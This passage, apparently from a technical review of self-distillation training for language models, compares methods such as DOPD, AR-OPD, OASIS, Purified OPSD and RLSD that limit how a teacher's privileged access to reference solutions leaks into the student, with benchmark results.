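Kaur and colleagues showed this with the larger teacher, which improved its student when the teacher had no access to the solutions and harmed it when the teacher did. The student wrote the attempts in both cases. When Kaur and colleagues tried a version of SD-Zero, the self-revision stage helped both an instruction-tuned model and a thinking model, but the OPSD stage that followed helped only the instruction-tuned one.

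*Self-Distilled RLVR* tracks the problem over 100 steps of OPSD. Validation accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell, while students referred more and more often to a solution they couldn't see. One student worked out an answer and then wrote, "But wait, the reference solution says 'No'". The KL divergence between student and teacher dipped briefly, then levelled off near its starting value, which is consistent with the mutual-information floor. With a separate teacher that saw no solution, the divergence fell steadily.

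The paper's explanation starts by splitting the update from one example into two parts:

$$g(c) = \bar g + \delta(c), \qquad \mathbb{E}_c[\delta(c)] = 0.$$

The first part moves the student towards the average teacher and shrinks as the student gets closer. The second depends on the particular solution and doesn't shrink. It averages to zero, but the researchers argue that its effects can still accumulate over many updates. The first part alone could also explain why the student refers to solutions it hasn't seen, if most teachers that read a solution tend to mention it.

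Giving the student less of the teacher's distribution didn't solve the problem. References to unseen solutions still increased when training used only the teacher's most likely token at each position, or only the student's. They were most common with the teacher's top token and least common with the student's.

### Choosing what the teacher sees

LEAP's disclosure test showed that a teacher can use hidden information productively if it doesn't reveal too much. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DOPD*, tested how much to reveal when an 8-billion-parameter teacher trains a 1.7-billion-parameter student, both with thinking off. C-Eval is a set of Chinese exam questions and LiveBench is a general test with regularly updated questions:

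| Hint | C-Eval | LiveBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 60.4 | 35.4 |
| No hint | 63.0 | 39.4 |
| Final answer | 59.5 | 36.7 |
| Steps with the working | 63.1 | 38.9 |
| Steps without the working | 71.3 | 49.8 |
| Short summary | 65.8 | 43.6 |

Showing the teacher the final answer worked worse than giving it no hint, while showing it a list of steps without the working helped most. Robert and Qader point out that this teacher is stronger than the student, and that answers seem to have little effect either way when a model teaches itself.

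DOPD also chooses how to train on each token. It shows the hint to both the teacher and a copy of the student, and measures how much they disagree about a token *y*:

$$\text{gap} = \big|\log \pi_T(y \mid h, c) - \log \pi_S(y \mid h, c)\big|.$$

The teacher and a copy of the student both have the hint, so a large gap between them should reflect a difference in ability. If the gap on a token is above average and the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the copy does, the student trains at full strength to match the teacher. If the gap is small and both models are confident, the student trains more weakly to match the teacher. On the remaining tokens, it trains weakly to match the copy.

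The hints and the token selection seem to help only when used together. On LiveBench, the full method scored 49.8. It scored 41.3 without the selection and 38.3 without the hint, while ordinary on-policy distillation, which uses neither, scored 40.9. Across eight tests, the full method averaged 51.4 and ordinary distillation averaged 43.9.

DOPD reduces the information problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the student's targets still come from models that have the hint. It also needs a stronger teacher, because the gap would start at zero if both roles used the same weights. The method adds another pass through the student and uses GPT-5.4 to write and check the hints. Yu and colleagues tested the method on general knowledge, reasoning, programming and images, but did not train agents in interactive environments.

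When a model teaches itself, a critique of its own attempt may be a better hint than a reference solution. Robert and Qader describe an experiment by Kara and Ersoy in which the critique copied the student's correct steps and rewrote only the wrong ones. Students scored 5.3 points higher with the critique than with a reference solution. The critique changed the teacher's predictions only at the mistakes, while the solution changed them throughout the attempt, even where the student was right. HINT applies a similar idea to agents by diagnosing their attempts turn by turn.

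Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, uses the whole solution but limits its influence. In this method, called AR-OPD, one teacher sees the first half of a solution without the answer, and another sees all of it. The student's target combines the two:

$$\log q = \log \pi_{\text{half}} + \lambda\,(\log \pi_{\text{full}} - \log \pi_{\text{half}}) - \log Z.$$

The student follows the half-informed teacher when λ is 0 and the fully informed one when λ is 1. Values in between give a weighted geometric mean of the two teachers' probabilities, like the ideal teacher in LEAP's theory. Suppose there are two possible next steps, and the half-informed teacher gives the first a probability of 20% while the fully informed one gives it 90%. With λ at 0.6, the target for that step is 68%.

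On seven tests of mathematics, programming, science and medicine, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 58.2% before training. It averaged 65.2% after training with the half-informed teacher, 67.9% with the fully informed one and 70.3% with AR-OPD. The AR-OPD average is probably somewhat inflated, because its two mathematics scores match the best results from different values of λ. The model scored 74.6% on MATH-500 with λ at 0.8, and 57.5% on the 2023 AMC with λ at 0.6. At 0.6, it scored only 71.6% on MATH-500, close to the 71.0% it scored with the fully informed teacher.

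AR-OPD also reduced how many responses relied on unsupported shortcuts, from an average of 13.0 per checkpoint to 7.5. The difference was smaller at the last checkpoint (23 vs. 18). The method needs two teacher passes for every attempt, and Zhang did not test it on agents.

### Scoring only successful attempts

Hossain and colleagues' recovery test showed that the solution helps the teacher far more on failed attempts than on successful ones. The smallest model recovered 37% of failed attempts unaided, 61% with only the final answer, and 77% with the full solution. In OPSD, 72% of the attempts used for training never reached a correct answer, mostly because they hit the 1,024-token limit. Most of the training was therefore on attempts where the teacher's advantage depended most on the solution.

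Their method, OASIS, restricts training to successful attempts:

1. The student makes eight attempts at each problem, and a program checks the answers.
2. The program keeps the shortest correct attempt. If there is none, the student skips the problem.
3. The teacher scores that attempt with another attempt at the same problem in its prompt, usually a failed one, in place of the written solution.

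The loss is the same as in OPSD. These are average scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and the 2025 HMMT:

| Model size | Before training | GRPO | OPSD | OASIS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7 billion | 37.1% | 37.7% | 40.2% | 40.7% |
| 4 billion | 59.9% | 60.5% | 61.8% | 63.7% |
| 8 billion | 62.6% | 62.9% | 62.8% | 65.8% |

OPSD's gain shrinks from 3.05 points for the smallest model to 0.14 for the largest, while OASIS gains between 3.2 and 3.8 points at every size. However, larger models may need more OPSD training. When Hossain and colleagues trained the models with OPSD on four times as many problems, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 63.6% and the 8-billion-parameter model reached 64.8%, cutting OASIS's lead to 0.1 points and one point, respectively.

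OASIS doesn't need written solutions, but it has to generate far more text than OPSD. With the smallest model, it produced 43.5 million tokens in 100 steps, compared with 2.8 million for OPSD. It used four times as many attempts as even the longer OPSD runs. About half of the problems contributed nothing to training because no attempt at them succeeded. OASIS can make a student more reliable on problems the student sometimes solves, but it gets no direct signal from problems the student can't solve.

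It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from privileged information. The teacher had thinking turned on and the student had it turned off, and this difference can improve a student even when the teacher sees only the problem. When the teacher sees a failed attempt instead of the solution, the correct answer affects training mainly by determining which attempts are chosen.

Robert and Qader describe a seemingly opposite finding by Armandpour and colleagues, that teachers' scores helped mainly on wrong attempts and were little better than noise on right ones. Armandpour and colleagues compared the scores with an ideal update, while Hossain and colleagues compared trained students, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Both are consistent with the teacher's feedback being more informative on failed attempts but harder for the student to use alone.

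All of the OASIS tests were on competition mathematics, mostly with one training run per condition.

### Removing the solution's influence from the scores

Shen and colleagues let the teacher see the full solution, then try to subtract the part of its advice that comes from the solution alone. Their method, Purified OPSD, does this with the second teacher from their analysis of OPSD's scores, which sees the solution but not the problem. The target probability for a token *v* is

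$$P(v) \propto \pi_0(v)\left(\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where π<sub>0</sub> is the starting model with only the problem, π<sub>T</sub> the usual teacher, π<sub>ref</sub> the teacher without the problem, and β controls how cautious the correction is.

Suppose β is 1 and the starting model gives "wait" a probability of 10% and the final answer 1%. The usual teacher, which has read the solution, gives "wait" 2% and the answer 60%, so ordinary OPSD would discourage "wait" and encourage the student to state the answer immediately. Now suppose the teacher without the problem gives "wait" 1% and the answer 60%. Dividing the usual teacher's probabilities by these gives ratios of 2 for "wait" and 1 for the answer. The new target multiplies the starting model's probabilities by these ratios, which raises "wait" to 20% and leaves the answer at 1% before normalization.

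A partly finished attempt often reveals what the problem is, so the second teacher may also favour steps that would help the student. The subtraction would then remove good advice along with the bad.

Still, this modified version of OPSD slightly improved thinking models in Qiu and Agarwal's mathematics tests, where ordinary OPSD made them worse. Shen and colleagues also report that it improved four thinking models on mathematics. Neither group tested the method on agents.

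Purified OPSD needs three passes through the frozen model for each attempt, while OPSD needs one. A pass over existing text is faster than generating a new attempt because the model can score all the tokens in parallel, but it still takes time. Robert and Qader cite a matched-budget comparison in which one step with an 8-billion-parameter model took 20.6 seconds for ordinary OPSD and 11.2 seconds for GRPO.

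### Letting the reward decide the direction

*Self-Distilled RLVR* proposes RLSD, which, like SSPO for search agents, checks the student's answer to set the direction of the update and uses the teacher to adjust its size. RLSD makes this adjustment for each token, and its teacher sees only the correct answer. In successful attempts, the adjustment factor is the teacher's probability for the token divided by the student's, and in failed attempts it is the inverse. RLSD limits the factor to between 0.8 and 1.2, so the teacher can't turn a penalty into a reward. At the start of training, RLSD averages this factor with 1, so the teacher can change a token's weight by at most 10%. In a failed attempt with a weight of −1, a token to which the teacher gives twice the student's probability then gets −0.9, and one to which it gives half the student's probability gets −1.1.

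The test used Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images:

| Training | Average of five tests |
| --- | --- |
| None | 51.5% |
| OPSD | 52.5% |
| GRPO and OPSD losses added together | 52.9% |
| GRPO | 53.9% |
| RLSD | 56.2% |

Adding the OPSD loss to the GRPO loss made the student slightly worse than GRPO alone. Combining a reward with an informed teacher therefore isn't enough, because the result also depends on what the teacher can change. RLSD adds only one teacher pass per attempt and needs no written solutions.

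However, the teacher's influence fades to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps, after which the method is the same as GRPO. A lead of 2.3 points is surprisingly large for such a small, temporary adjustment, so the experiment needs repeating.

Results with search agents also give some support to this kind of limit. SSPO and ISA-Distill both made agents more accurate than the comparison methods did, without generally making them search less.
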